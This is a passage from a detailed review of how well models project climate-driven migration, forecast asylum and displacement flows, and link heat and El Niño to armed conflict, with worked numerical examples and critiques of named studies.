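Schewe and Beyer use a stylised equation to explain what such a regression assumes. Let m be the number of migrants, C the climate variables and X everything else that matters, such as income, politics and family ties. A system-wide model tries to describe the whole flow:

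m = f(C, X)

A marginal-effects model seeks only the effect of the weather, with other influences held fixed. It assumes that climate and everything else act separately, so that m = g(C) × h(X). Nobody can measure all of X, so the model replaces h(X) with a constant b for each country, or with a simple trend. It usually also assumes that g is a power of C. That leaves

m = b × C^α

and, after taking logarithms of both sides,

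log m = log b + α · log C

The regression estimates α. If α is 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in C goes with about a 0.5 per cent increase in migration in any country, rich or poor, and in any year.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has an average income of $1,000 and 20 very hot days a year, and 10,000 people emigrate annually. In its records, hotter years have fewer emigrants, because poor harvests use up the money people need for the journey. The regression gives α = −0.2. A forecaster expects 40 hot days a year by 2100 and calculates 10,000 × 2^(−0.2), or about 8,700 emigrants, so climate change appears to prevent about 1,300 departures a year.

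But by 2100 the average income is $4,000, and a family can still pay for the journey after a bad harvest. Heat therefore increases emigration, and the true α is +0.5. Without any extra heat, higher incomes would have raised emigration to 20,000 a year. With 40 hot days, the true number is 20,000 × 2^(0.5), or about 28,300. Climate change adds about 8,300 departures a year, so the projected effect had the wrong sign. The forecaster measured the past effect of heat correctly but wrongly assumed that it would stay the same as the country grew richer.

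Pooling poor and middle-income countries wouldn't fix this. With equal numbers of each, the regression might give an α of about 0.15, which is right for neither group. It would be better to add a term that lets the effect of heat vary with income, and some researchers do include such interactions. But they have to know which interactions matter and be able to measure them. According to Schewe and Beyer, the standard scenarios have global GDP growing by a factor of three to eight by 2100, so leaving out an interaction that matters can cause serious errors over such long periods.

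Migration also affects later migration. People who leave reduce the number who could still go, but they may help relatives follow by finding them a room and a job. The simple equation includes neither effect. Beyer, Schewe and Abel recommend machine-learning methods such as neural networks, which can learn complicated interactions from data. But those methods need many observations, and migration data are scarce where climate stress is worst.

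### Seven models for one continent

Schewe and Beyer found seven models that make projections for a whole continent or the world, and extracted figures for Africa around 2050 under medium-high or high emissions. The table compares the cumulative number of additional movements due to climate change, in millions.

| Model | Climate inputs | Across borders | Within countries | Matches past trends? |
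|---|---|---|---|---|
| General equilibrium | Temperature, disasters, sea level | +3 to +9 | −7 to +2 | No test found |
| Population gravity (Groundswell's African successor) | Water, crops, ecosystems, floods, sea level | – | +50 to +110 | No test found |
| Agent-based (end of century) | Drought | more than +5 | more than +4 | No test found |
| Dynamic migration model | Temperature, through its effect on GDP | +0.02 to +0.4 | – | No |
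| Bayesian gravity regression | Water, crops | +0.2 to +1.9 | – | No |
| Panel regression | Temperature, rainfall | +15 to +30 | – | No test found |
| Two-stage regression (2012) | Temperature, rainfall | +30 to +280 | – | No test found |

The first four are system-wide models and the other three are marginal-effects models. Their projections of cross-border movement span about three orders of magnitude. Schewe and Beyer dropped the highest, which is more than ten years old, and the lowest, which covers only the effect of temperature on national income. The remaining projections still differ by about two orders of magnitude, from a few hundred thousand people to 30 million. For movement within countries, some models project that climate change will raise the total and others that it will lower it. Researchers built these models independently and with rigorous methods, but the results differ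 more than the early predictions that Gemenne reviewed in 2011.

Some of the spread comes from comparing unlike things. A model that includes only the effect of heat on GDP should give a smaller number than one that also includes floods and rising seas. Several entries were also converted from other estimates. For example, Cattaneo and colleagues projected 100 to 200 million additional movements worldwide, which Schewe and Beyer multiplied by about one-eighth, Africa's share of international migration today, to get a figure for Africa. Schewe and Beyer also had to infer the 2012 figure from annual numbers for the end of the century.

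Still, a conversion of that sort is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The regressions use similar methods but project around 1 million, around 20 million and up to 280 million. An African government that wanted to know how many additional people would cross the continent's borders by 2050 could find support in the literature for almost any answer, from too few to notice to enough to dominate politics.

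Beyer and Schewe's 2025 review did not support another common assumption, that most climate migration will take place within countries. They had written with Abel in 2023 that this was likely. Of three studies that covered both internal and international migration, one had more people moving internally, one had more moving internationally, and the third had about the same number of each.

A model that reproduced past changes in migration would deserve more trust than the others. Schewe and Beyer found comparisons with past changes for only two of the seven models, the dynamic migration model and the Bayesian regression, and neither reproduced them. Schewe co-authored the dynamic model and Groundswell, so he is partly assessing his own work. It would be odd to trust the other five models more just because they are untested.

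### Explaining differences between countries, but not changes over time

Gravity regressions often seem to fit migration data extremely well. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a model that does worse.

The fit can be misleading because flows between different pairs of countries vary so much in size. Suppose 100,000 people move along one route this year and 120,000 next year, while on another route the number falls from 100 to 80. A model gives 110,000 and then 100,000 for the first route, and 90 and then 110 for the second. It gets the direction of change wrong on both routes. Yet its R², calculated on logarithms as is usual in this field, is above 0.99, because most of the variation in the data is the difference in size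 between the two routes, which the model reproduces.

Schewe and Beyer cite a test they both worked on, in which researchers fitted four gravity regressions to annual migration from 206 countries to 37 mostly rich ones between 1995 and 2019. With all the data pooled, R² ranged from 62 to 95 per cent. But all four models were worse at explaining changes from one year to the next than simply assuming the same average rate of change for every route in every year.

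The two models with the best overall fit included a separate constant for each pair of countries. This constant captures everything permanent about a route, such as a shared language or a short distance, so it raises R² without explaining any change over time. The models' estimates for a single route over time were still worse than that route's own average for about four routes in ten, and for about nine in ten without the constants.

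The researchers also estimated the effects of income and population separately for each route. For around half the routes, an effect had the opposite sign from the one in the pooled data, although the individual estimates are rough because each route had only a short run of years. For climate projections, this means that even if hot countries have more emigrants than cool ones, a country won't necessarily have more as it gets hotter. Hot countries may have more emigrants for other reasons, such as a colonial past or a large neighbour that needs workers.

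Two other research teams defend gravity regressions. In *Gravity Predictions of International Migration Flows*, Fernández-Huertas Moraga and López Molina (2024) report that their model, which has a constant for each pair of countries, predicted 2015–2020 migration flows about as well as leading statistical models that use a different method. *Gravity Models for Global Migration Flows* reports better out-of-sample predictions than those of other global models.

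These results are a reason to take gravity models seriously for forecasts a few years ahead. But matching competing models over one five-year period is easier than explaining why migration rose or fell, and it lends little support to a projection for 2050 and even less to the climate part of that projection. In Fernández-Huertas Moraga and López Molina's main model, climate affects migration only through GDP. They attribute almost half the growth in international migration that they expect by 2050 to population growth in the countries of origin.

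The climate effect itself is also hard to estimate. In *Climate and International Migration Flows*, Vestby, Tollefsen and Buhaug varied the choices researchers make in setting up a gravity regression and found that these choices substantially affect the estimated effects of temperature and rainfall. Uncertainty in the migration data, which published studies had not taken into account, also mattered a good deal. They concluded that researchers know less about the size and consistency of these effects than the published estimates suggest.

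They also doubt that the method can isolate cause and effect. It treats each route as a separate experiment, but a drought in one country can also change migration on its neighbours' routes, for example if its emigrants take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other migrants. Most international migrants move between countries with fairly similar climates, often neighbours.

Published studies contradict each other, as one would expect from this. Beyer, Schewe and Abel cite as examples two studies that find higher temperatures increase international migration and three that find no significant effect or the opposite one. For disasters, the split is four to three. In several studies where a climate variable was statistically significant, adding it to the model hardly changed R². Vestby and colleagues also report that climate variables are poor predictors of international migration. A real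 effect can still be of little use for prediction, as in the earlier example of the drought and the risk of conflict, but here the size of the effect is also in doubt.

### The Luxembourg backcast

The strongest claim that a long-range model has passed a test comes from the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER), where Burzyński works. The institute's online dashboard of climate migration uses a general equilibrium model with small cells. LISER's *Model validation* describes two checks of the model.

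For the first test, they used an older, coarser version of the model that works with whole countries. They had calibrated it to 2010, and they ran it backwards to 1980 for 179 countries. They then plotted the modelled number of emigrants from each country against World Bank data for that year, fitted a line through the points and calculated R².

This is a fair test of whether the model gets the size of each country's emigrant population roughly right, and a model that was wrong by a factor of a hundred would fail it. But it is a weak test of whether the model can explain change. If three countries had 8 million, 800,000 and 80,000 emigrants in 1980, and 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 in 2010, using the 2010 figures as estimates for 1980 would give numbers 25 per cent too high every time. The fitted line would still pass through all three points, with a perfect R² of 1. LISER doesn't report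 how well the 2010 figures alone would have matched those for 1980, so its R² can't show that the model improves on that benchmark.

The second check compares the dashboard model's own international flows for 2010–2020 with six sets of figures. One is a UN count of migrants living abroad in 2020, and the other five are different estimates of the decade's flows, all by the same two demographers. The model comes very close to one of the five, which LISER attributes to both being built on migration rates. The agreement therefore partly reflects a shared assumption. And since the check again compares countries over a single period, it can't show whether the model would have predicted a rise or fall in migration.

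LISER concludes that the model is good enough to use for international flows, and calls it a "reasonable conjecture" that its projections of movement within countries are similarly good. It adds that the projections are trustworthy as an extrapolation of the world of 2010, as long as users remember that they leave out wars, health crises and changes in migration policy. Those are large omissions for a projection to 2050. Both checks also concern total migration, and a model can get the total right but be far off on the small part due to climate change.

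### People who stay

Projections of migrant numbers leave out the people whom climate change prevents from leaving. *More people too poor to move* (Rikani et al., 2023) starts from the observation that emigration is relatively low from both very poor regions and rich countries. As a poor country's income rises, more people can afford to leave, but once incomes are high enough, fewer want to. Climate damage that makes a poor country poorer can therefore reduce emigration. The dynamic model in the table includes this effect, which helps explain why its projections are so low.

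Benveniste, Oppenheimer and Fleurbaey (2022) studied people who can't afford to migrate to another country. They used an integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy and the climate together, to compare several scenarios of social and economic development. Their main result, given in the paper's title, is that "climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility." Milan and Standardi (2025) cite the study in *Climate mobility modeling* for its account of how a lack of money shapes immobility.

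Schewel and colleagues divide people who stay into those who want to stay, those who have never seriously considered leaving, and those who want to leave but can't. A model calibrated on migration records can't distinguish these groups, since none of them crosses a border. Yet a government that wanted to help the last group would need to know how many people are in it and where they live.

Totals also don't show differences among those who do move. In rural Ethiopia, more men migrate for work during droughts, while fewer women move away to marry, according to a 2012 study that Schewel and colleagues cite. They also write that when Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, people with money and contacts tended to go to other states and others moved within Louisiana. Those without transport were stuck in the city and died in disproportionate numbers.

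A low migration projection isn't necessarily good news. Burzyński and colleagues expect that under current migration laws, only a small fraction of the people harmed by climate change will manage to leave their countries, and they regard poverty as the real threat.

### What planners ask of the models

Ober et al. reviewed 37 approaches to modelling future climate migration, including reports from outside academic journals. They left out short-range warnings and studies that estimate only how many people are at risk. Eleven approaches deal only with Bangladesh or the United States, and 17 cover only movement within countries. Just over a quarter treat sea-level rise as the main or only hazard. Almost all project migration to 2050 or later.

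Which places the models cover depends more on data and methods than on need. Migration records are patchy or missing in many of the places most vulnerable to climate change. The methods that best capture how people decide whether to move are the hardest to transfer, so a convincing model of one Bangladeshi district may be of little use in Niger.

The reviewers also consulted 19 people, among them donors, national officials, city planners and activists. These people used projections to win political support, set long-term strategy, design projects and plan locally. They consistently wanted things that current models are largely not built to deliver. Governments have to decide, for example, whether to relocate an exposed community or wait for people to leave on their own, and how a city can absorb unexpected newcomers. Most budgets run for a few years, whereas the climate inputs to the models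 come in ten-year steps.

Ober et al. suggest that policymakers may need better numbers less than they need to know which tool to use for which question, and which questions can't be answered with any existing model. This fits the view of Schewel and colleagues, who reviewed 30 models and concluded that they can't yet provide reliable numbers. They recommend using the models to explore possible futures and test the effects of policies. For example, a city could check whether its water supply would cope with both the lowest and the highest projection of arrivals, without assuming that either is accurate.

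The 19 policymakers were least likely to know the models with the strongest academic credentials. The projections they knew best came from the World Bank, the news organisation ProPublica and First Street, a company that sells climate-risk data. They may well have been unaware of the dispute in academic journals over whether models of this kind can explain any change in migration.

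## How well can displacement and asylum flows be forecast months or a year ahead?

Unlike a projection for 2050, a forecast of next year's asylum applications can soon be checked against government counts. Such checks are also relevant to the well-known claim that rising temperatures could nearly triple asylum applications to the European Union by the end of the century.

### From past weather to the year 2100

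In *Asylum Applications Respond to Temperature Fluctuations* (2017), Missirian and Schlenker compared asylum applications from 103 countries between 2000 and 2014 with the weather in those countries. They paid particular attention to maize-growing areas because many people in these countries work in agriculture, as Axios' *Faced with rising temperatures, people may seek asylum* explains.

Asylum applications to Europe were lowest when the growing season in the applicants' home country averaged about 20°C, which suits most crops, and higher when it was hotter or colder. In unusually hot years, applications therefore rose from hot countries such as Iraq and Pakistan but fell from cooler ones such as Serbia and Peru, according to State of the Planet's *Hotter Temperatures Will Accelerate Migration of Asylum-Seekers to Europe, Says Study* (2017). Total rainfall was not an important predictor.

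In *Asylum Applications Respond to Temperature Fluctuations*, Missirian and Schlenker then applied this relationship to climate projections. Applications in their sample averaged 351,000 a year. "Holding everything else constant", they project that by the end of the century applications would increase by 28 per cent, or 98,000 a year, under moderate emissions, and by 188 per cent, or 660,000 a year, under high emissions.

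Schlenker was confident that the past relationship is causal. He argued that short-term changes in the weather are random, so they shouldn't coincide with other influences, such as whether a country is a democracy (Greshko, 2017, *Future Warming Could Worsen Europe's Refugee Crisis*). Jan Selby, a political scientist, thought the relationship was a coincidence, since temperatures and refugee numbers had both risen since 2000. The study allowed for shocks that all countries shared, which should remove a general rise in both, but would not remove a coincidence within a few countries, for example if several of Iraq's hottest years happened to fall during its wars.

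Even if the past effect is causal, the figures for 2100 hold only if it stays the same for the rest of the century. Missirian herself urged caution about this. Farmers may switch to better-suited crops or move within their own country, and she told Greshko that the effect of temperature "could go either way".

Politics would also have to stay the same. In March 2016 the EU and Turkey agreed to stop irregular crossings into Europe. *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2022) reports that asylum applications in Europe averaged 123,308 a month from October 2015 to September 2016 and 63,170 a month over the following year. That fall, equal to about 720,000 applications a year, is larger than the increase projected for 2100 under high emissions. The agreement and an easing of fighting in the Middle East, both political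 changes, contributed to it.

### Does the weather help to predict next year's applications?

In *Climatic conditions are weak predictors of asylum migration*, Schutte, Vestby and colleagues (2021) tested how much weather data help to predict asylum applications in the EU. They used data on 175 countries from 1999 to 2018 to try to predict how many people from each country would apply for the first time, relative to its population.

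They used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 500 people died in battle and whether average income was above $10,000. It then predicts the average outcome among past cases with the same answers. A random forest can pick up combinations of conditions that the researchers never specified, for example that drought matters only in countries at war.

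Schutte and colleagues trained the models on 1999–2002 and predicted 2003, then trained them on 2000–2003 and predicted 2004, and so on up to 2018. They compared three models, each with five predictors of its own:

| Model | Predictors |
|---|---|
| Violence | Battle deaths, people living near fighting, political killings and torture, freedom of movement, homicides |
| Economy | Income per person, its growth, international connections, education, infant mortality |
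| Climate | Temperature, unusually dry and unusually wet growing seasons, and three-year averages of each |

All three also included basic facts about each country, such as its population and its distance from the EU. A fourth model used everything.

The violence model had the smallest average error, followed by the economy model, and the climate model had the largest. The violence model also beat the model that used all the predictors. This can happen because a model with more predictors is more likely to fit noise, and four years of data on 175 countries give at most 700 observations.

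Yet when the same researchers ran an ordinary regression on their data, temperature was statistically significant, with a U-shaped effect like the one Missirian and Schlenker found. The two results are compatible, because a real effect can be too small to improve a forecast much. Temperature also varies much less from year to year within a country than it does between countries, so it mainly helps identify which countries usually produce many applicants.

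The climate model's predictions of asylum applications hardly changed with the drought measures. If drought reliably caused wars that made people flee within a year or so, the model should have predicted the applications well. Violence data could not have masked this effect, because the model didn't include any.

Battle deaths made little difference to the predictions until they reached about 500 a year, and then the predicted number of applications rose steadily. Economic and climate data helped mainly to predict applications from countries at peace, which tend to have few applicants. *Can the effects of climatic change predict asylum migration to Europe?* (Schutte, Vestby and colleagues, 2021) attributes the growing importance of economic data in the last years of the study to the crisis in Venezuela.

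The main test used predictors from the year before the asylum application. Schutte and colleagues also tried data from the same year and from two years earlier, training periods of up to 12 years, and forecasts up to eight years ahead. Climate data remained comparatively weak predictors in each case. The models also gave similar results when trained only on the years before the Arab Spring of 2011, so the Syrian war doesn't explain why the violence data predicted well.

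The study by Schutte and colleagues uses one figure per country per year, so a severe drought in one province can disappear from the national average if it rained elsewhere. It also covers only people who reached the EU, whereas most people displaced by drought probably stay in their own country or go to a neighboring one. Schutte and colleagues write that the data are too poor for a similar test of internal displacement. Their temperature measure gives most weight to places where many people live, while Missirian and Schlenker looked at farmland, so the study is not an exact test of the earlier finding. Still, it undermines the idea that governments could predict the next rise in asylum applications from the weather.

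### Four systems and their published errors

Agencies that have to house or feed displaced people have built forecasting systems. The EU's asylum agency and the European Commission built the one that Carammia and colleagues describe. The Danish Refugee Council, a charity, has used a model called Foresight since 2020. *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) explains that model. Another model, Flee, simulates where refugees go. *Walking Through Complex Spatial Patterns of Climate and Conflict-Induced Displacements* (Carranza, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs possible displacement routes through Somalia.

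| System | Target | Lead time | Benchmark | Published error | Independent accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU asylum agency | Applications by country of origin and destination | 1–4 weeks | Extrapolation from past applications | 7% for Syrians in Germany (benchmark 15.2%) | None found |
| Foresight | All displaced people from a country | 1–3 years | Same as now; UN response plans | 19% on average over 188 forecasts | None found |
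| Flee | Share of refugees reaching each camp | Day by day, once the total is given | Simple rules | Under 25% in wrong camp after day 12 | None found |
| Somalia routes | Possible paths between settlements | None | None | None | None found |

The percentages are not comparable, because some targets are much harder to forecast than others. A total that includes everyone displaced over the past decade changes slowly, whereas weekly asylum applications can fall sharply because an office closes for Christmas.

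### A few weeks ahead in Europe

The EU system builds a separate model for each pair of countries, such as Syria and Germany, and updates it every week. It uses news reports of events in the country of origin, irregular crossings at the EU's borders, and the share of asylum claims that each European country accepts. It also uses Google searches for 17 topics, including passports, refugees and possible destinations. It does not use weather data as a separate input.

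A statistical method called an elastic net selects the predictors that have worked recently and drops most of the others. For Syrians in Germany, the useful predictors at first included asylum acceptance rates in Greece and online searches in Syria about Egypt. From the summer of 2018, searches about Germany, Greece and Lebanon became more useful. Such searches can predict departures without causing them.

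Carammia and colleagues tested the system on the period from April 2017 to September 2019, giving it only the data available at the time of each forecast. They compared it with an ARIMA model, which extrapolates from recent applications alone. The system was more accurate for nearly all of the 70 combinations of origin and destination. For Syrians in Germany, its average error was less than half the ARIMA model's. In the four weeks after 30 December 2018, 3,424 Afghans applied for asylum across Europe. The system had forecast 3,445 and the ARIMA model 2,826.

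These are good results against a sensible benchmark, but the developers ran the test themselves, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because the weekly asylum data are confidential. The test also begins after the surge of 2015–2016, which was the main reason for building such a system. The developers argue that the forecasts are reliable because they almost always stayed within a band around the moving average of actual applications. This shows that the forecasts were close to the recent trend, but it doesn't test their calibration.

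A four-week forecast gives agencies enough time to move staff between asylum offices, but not to build a reception centre. *Forecasting bilateral asylum seeker flows with high-dimensional data and machine learning techniques* (Boss, Groeger and colleagues, 2024) tests longer-range forecasts of monthly asylum applications to the EU from 157 countries. At lead times of three to twelve months, a combination of two machine-learning methods was more accurate than a random walk, which predicts no change from the latest figure. For the largest flows, a model that used only Google search data also beat the random walk. So there is some evidence of forecasting skill up to a year ahead, at least for people who reach Europe.

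### A year ahead, and the surprise of 2025

Foresight forecasts the total number of people from a country who are displaced, inside and outside its borders. It uses 148 indicators of the economy, security, government, society and the environment, including disasters, water and food. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast Report 2023* claims "a high degree of accuracy" for forecasts one to three years ahead.

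According to the Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023), half of 188 forecasts were within 10 per cent of the actual number. About 60 per cent of the forecasts were too low. The average error was 19 per cent, nearly twice the median, which suggests that some forecasts were very wrong.

A forecast of total displacement can have an error below 10 per cent and still miss all the new displacement. If a country has 3 million displaced people and a new offensive displaces 300,000 more, a forecast of "no change" is only 9 per cent too low, though it misses everyone who fled that year. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast of no change is "very competitive" in long crises such as Afghanistan's. The record of 188 forecasts gives no comparable error for that benchmark, so we can't tell from it how much Foresight improves on assuming no change.

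In one of two other tests that Nair and colleagues reported, the average error for Afghanistan rose from 6.9 per cent one year ahead to 7.6 per cent three years ahead, and for Myanmar from 8.1 to 20 per cent. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part from the other four. Unless the researchers keep the years in order, the model can learn from years later than the one it is predicting, which no real forecaster can do.

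The second test compared Foresight with the UN's humanitarian response plans, in which experts on the ground estimate future displacement. Foresight was more accurate in 9 of the 13 countries with usable figures. This result is encouraging, but if both methods were equally good, Foresight would still be more accurate in at least nine countries about 13 per cent of the time by chance. Nair and colleagues did not have enough data to check whether the model's ranges were the right width.

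The forecasts were worst when a crisis was new. Foresight would not have predicted that close to a million people, mostly Rohingya, would flee Myanmar in 2017. It also missed the 2022 exodus from Ukraine because its forecasts for that year used data from before the invasion.

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, had pointed out this weakness before Nair's paper and the war in Ukraine. In 2020 it arranged for staff of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, to review the model's design and documents, though they did not run a new test of its accuracy. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* reports that the reviewers found Foresight suitable for national planning in long crises but unable to capture sudden displacement. The Centre's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020) adds that aid workers can't use it for real-time decisions.

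The Danish Refugee Council's forecast for 2025 can be roughly checked against the outcome. In March 2025, the council expected the number of displaced people to rise by 4.2 million that year, its highest such forecast since 2021, as Dawn reported. It expected Sudan and Myanmar to account for nearly half of the displacement forecast for 2025 and 2026. Instead, the worldwide total fell from a record 123.2 million to 117.8 million, according to Egeland (2026), in *117.8 million people displaced*. UNRIC's *UN Refugee Agency* reports that 14.7 million people went home, with sharp increases in returns in Afghanistan, Sudan and Syria.

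Adding Foresight's forecast rise to the previous year's total gives 127.4 million, which is 8 per cent too high. The simplest benchmark, assuming no change from the previous year, would have been 5 per cent too high. By this measure, Foresight's error was small enough to count among its better results, although it forecast a rise when the total fell and was less accurate than the benchmark. The comparison is rough because Foresight covers only the countries with the most displacement, and its errors for individual countries may have been larger or smaller.

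Foresight forecasts how many people are displaced in total, not how many flee during the year. Press reports, however, presented the 4.2 million as people whom war would drive from their homes. By that measure the forecast was far too low, because about 5.4 million people fled abroad in 2025 and IDMC counted some 32 million movements within countries due to conflict.

The next forecast, from April 2026, is again for an increase of 4.2 million, this time by the end of 2027. It leaves out people fleeing the war in the Middle East because its data stop at the end of 2025, according to Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027*. For shorter-term forecasts, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) is working with a newer Danish Refugee Council model that predicts displacement three to four months ahead.

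UNHCR has tried another approach to sudden crises. Henningsen argues in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (2025) that even when models forecast conflict accurately, it is often unclear which events will make large numbers of people flee. Each month, her model combines conflict forecasts with economic, political and demographic data to estimate the risk of a large or suddenly growing flow of refugees.

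Warnings of this kind can be useful even if many are false alarms. Suppose there are 20 surges in 1,000 country-months, and a model warns of 16 of them but also raises the alarm in 5 per cent of the other 980. It issues 65 warnings, of which 49 are false. An agency might accept that many false alarms if it responds to each warning only by checking its stocks, but probably not if it responds by flying in tents.

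### Where people go once they have fled

Flee is an agent-based model in which simulated refugees move along a network of roads between towns, conflict zones and camps. It does not predict how many people will flee. Each day, agents in a conflict zone are very likely to move on and agents in a camp are very unlikely to. Agents who move are more likely to go to nearby places than distant ones.

Flee's developers, Suleimenova, Bell and Groen, tested it in 2017 on conflicts in Burundi, the Central African Republic and Mali. After the first 12 days, it consistently predicted the correct camp for more than 75 per cent of refugees, and it was more accurate than simpler methods. But the developers supplied the total number of refugees and the locations of the fighting, both of which a forecaster would have to predict. If an agency prepares for 50,000 refugees and 150,000 arrive, each camp will have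 only a third of the tents it needs, even if Flee predicts each camp's share perfectly.

*AI-enhanced ABM approach for forced displacement predictions* (2025) lists Flee among several agent-based models of displacement and notes that such models need a lot of data and are hard to calibrate and validate. Flee has at least been tested numerically against recorded arrivals.

The Somali study by Carranza and colleagues simulates the routes displaced people took, but does not yet forecast displacement. They used 20,220 displacement records from February to June 2025, which show where people started and ended up but not their routes. They linked these places into a network and simulated up to 1,000 journeys between each pair, with busy links more likely to be used. For each place along the way, they noted why people had left it, such as drought, floods or fighting.

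Drought was the most likely hazard at every stage of the simulated journeys. The risk of floods fell quickly after the first steps, and the risk of conflict fell more slowly. Carranza and colleagues say these are routes people could have taken, and their data contain no real routes for comparison. The model also ignores dates, so a simulated traveller can encounter a flood that ended months earlier. An aid agency might use the results to choose which places to ask about, but not yet to decide where to send water next month.

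### Why storms and floods give better warning than drought

Carranza and colleagues suggest that people escape floods in a few steps because floods are local, whereas someone who leaves one dry district may well arrive in another. The limited area affected also makes displacement from floods and storms easier to forecast. Once meteorologists know a storm's likely path, planners can count the people living there. If 200,000 people live in a cyclone's path and 40 to 60 per cent left during similar storms, a reasonable forecast is that 80,000 to 120,000 will leave. Within a week or two planners can see whether the forecast was right, and after a dozen storms they know how far to trust the method.

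Drought develops slowly, so forecasters often know months ahead that a harvest is likely to fail. But they don't know how people will respond, since some families stay through several bad harvests and others can't afford to leave. Schutte and colleagues included drought over three years as well as one, but a longer average can't capture effects whose timing varies from family to family. Displacement records probably also miss many of the people who do leave, so models have little data to learn from.

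Forecasters have an advantage with storms and floods only days or weeks ahead. In January, nobody knows which coasts the year's cyclones will hit, and a single large evacuation can change the annual total. A forecast that disaster displacement in 2025 would match the 2024 figure would have been about 54 per cent too high. Several months ahead, forecasters may know more about a coming drought than a coming storm, as they do when an El Niño like that of 2026 is developing. They still have to guess how many people will leave.

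## Do heat and drought raise the risk of armed conflict?

Violence in a country predicted its asylum applications better than its weather did, but the weather may affect the violence. If hot years and droughts start wars or make them deadlier, they also displace people indirectly. Researchers have argued about whether heat and drought affect war since at least 2009, when Burke and others linked warm years to civil war in Africa.

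### Comparing a place with itself

In *A Climate of Conflicts?*, Buhaug and Rudolfsen (2015) put the risk of civil conflict at seven to ten times higher in dry and tropical climates than in continental ones, but saw little evidence that variations in the climate explain the gap. In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) illustrate the difficulty of comparing countries with Norway and Nigeria, which differ not only in climate but also in history, culture and politics, and in ways nobody can fully measure.

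Many researchers therefore compare Nigeria in hot years with Nigeria in cooler ones. The usual model is

Cᵢₜ = β × Wᵢₜ + μᵢ + θₜ + εᵢₜ

C is the amount of conflict in place i and year t, and W is the weather there. The constant μᵢ accounts for the place's permanent features, and θₜ accounts for whatever affected all places that year, such as the end of the Cold War. β is the effect of weather on conflict, and the error ε is what remains.

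Suppose a hot lowland had conflict in 6 of its 20 cooler years and 8 of its 20 hotter years, while a cool highland had conflict in 1 of its 20 cooler years and 2 of its 20 hotter years. Comparing hotter with cooler years within each place gives an effect of 10 percentage points in the lowland and 5 in the highland. Comparing the two places gives a gap of 27.5 points, because the lowland had conflict in 35 per cent of all years and the highland in 7.5 per cent. Someone who made only the second comparison might attribute the whole gap to heat.

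Comparing hot and cool years supports a causal reading because a corrupt government or an ethnic grievance can't make a year hot. But researchers can lose this advantage by controlling for variables that heat itself affects. If heat leads to fighting only by ruining harvests, a regression that holds income fixed compares hot and cool years in which farmers earned the same, so it shows no effect of heat.

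The method measures the effect of weather, and as with asylum applications, that effect may change as the climate warms. Each degree may do less harm than it used to if farmers adapt, or more if they run down their savings and groundwater. Comparing hot years with cool ones can't show which will happen.

### El Niño as an experiment

*Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate* (Hsiang, Meng and Cane, 2011) uses the largest natural year-to-year variation in the world's weather, the swing between El Niño and La Niña. The eastern tropical Pacific is unusually warm in El Niño years, when most tropical land becomes hotter and drier, and unusually cool in La Niña years.

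They divided countries into two groups according to whether most people live in areas whose temperature follows this cycle. They then calculated the chance that a country in each group would see a new civil conflict in a given year from 1950 to 2004. A conflict counted as new if it killed more than 25 people and had been inactive for at least two years.

In the strongly affected countries, the chance of a new conflict was 3 per cent in La Niña years and 6 per cent in El Niño years. In the other countries, it stayed at 2 per cent. The timing is also consistent with an effect of El Niño. Where monthly data exist, El Niño and La Niña years have similar numbers of new conflicts until the Pacific warms or cools around the middle of the year, after which El Niño years have more.

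The second group of countries, which El Niño affects less, matters because El Niño reaches the whole tropics at once. A separate constant for each year would absorb El Niño's effect along with everything else that happened that year, so the researchers had to rely on trends and on these less affected countries to rule out coincidence. They had only 54 years of data after dropping 1989 as an outlier, though the result held when they included it.

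The paper's best-known estimate is that El Niño may have played a part in 21 per cent of civil conflicts since 1950. The researchers assumed that without the cycle, the strongly affected countries would have had a constant 3 per cent risk of conflict, the same as in La Niña years. If the risk in neutral years lies between 3 and 6 per cent, the cycle also prevents some conflicts in La Niña years, and its net contribution is smaller than 21 per cent. The researchers also found weak evidence that about 40 per cent of the conflicts linked to El Niño would have happened later anyway.

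A study published in May 2026 extends the record to 2023 and covers 555 conflicts, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026). It again found more conflict in El Niño years than in La Niña years, though much of its data overlaps with the earlier study's. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that the risk rose only once drought passed certain thresholds, and that the pattern differed between large regions and small areas. The study also found that both phases of the Indian Ocean Dipole, a similar cycle in another ocean, raised the risk in places such as the Horn of Africa, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*.

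According to an analysis published on allAfrica (2026), a very strong El Niño between December 2026 and February 2027 could threaten peace in Africa, with drought in the south and possible floods in the east. If the 2011 estimate is right, the roughly 90 strongly affected countries should together see five or six new conflicts in an El Niño year and two or three in a La Niña year. But if conflicts start independently of one another, about one El Niño year in ten would still bring two or fewer. The number of new conflicts in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence for or against the theory.

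The theory also doesn't cover gradual warming. When the 2011 study came out, Cane said it did not prove that long-run climate change "would have the same sort of impact on conflict" (Inside Climate News, *Climate Shifts Drove Wars in 90-Plus Nations Since 1950, Study Shows*).

### One average for sixty studies

Two years later, in 2013, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel tried to settle the matter by combining the available research. They selected 60 studies that compared populations with themselves over time, and reanalysed the data from some that originally had not. They defined conflict very broadly, including everything from drivers honking their horns in the heat to the collapse of ancient empires.

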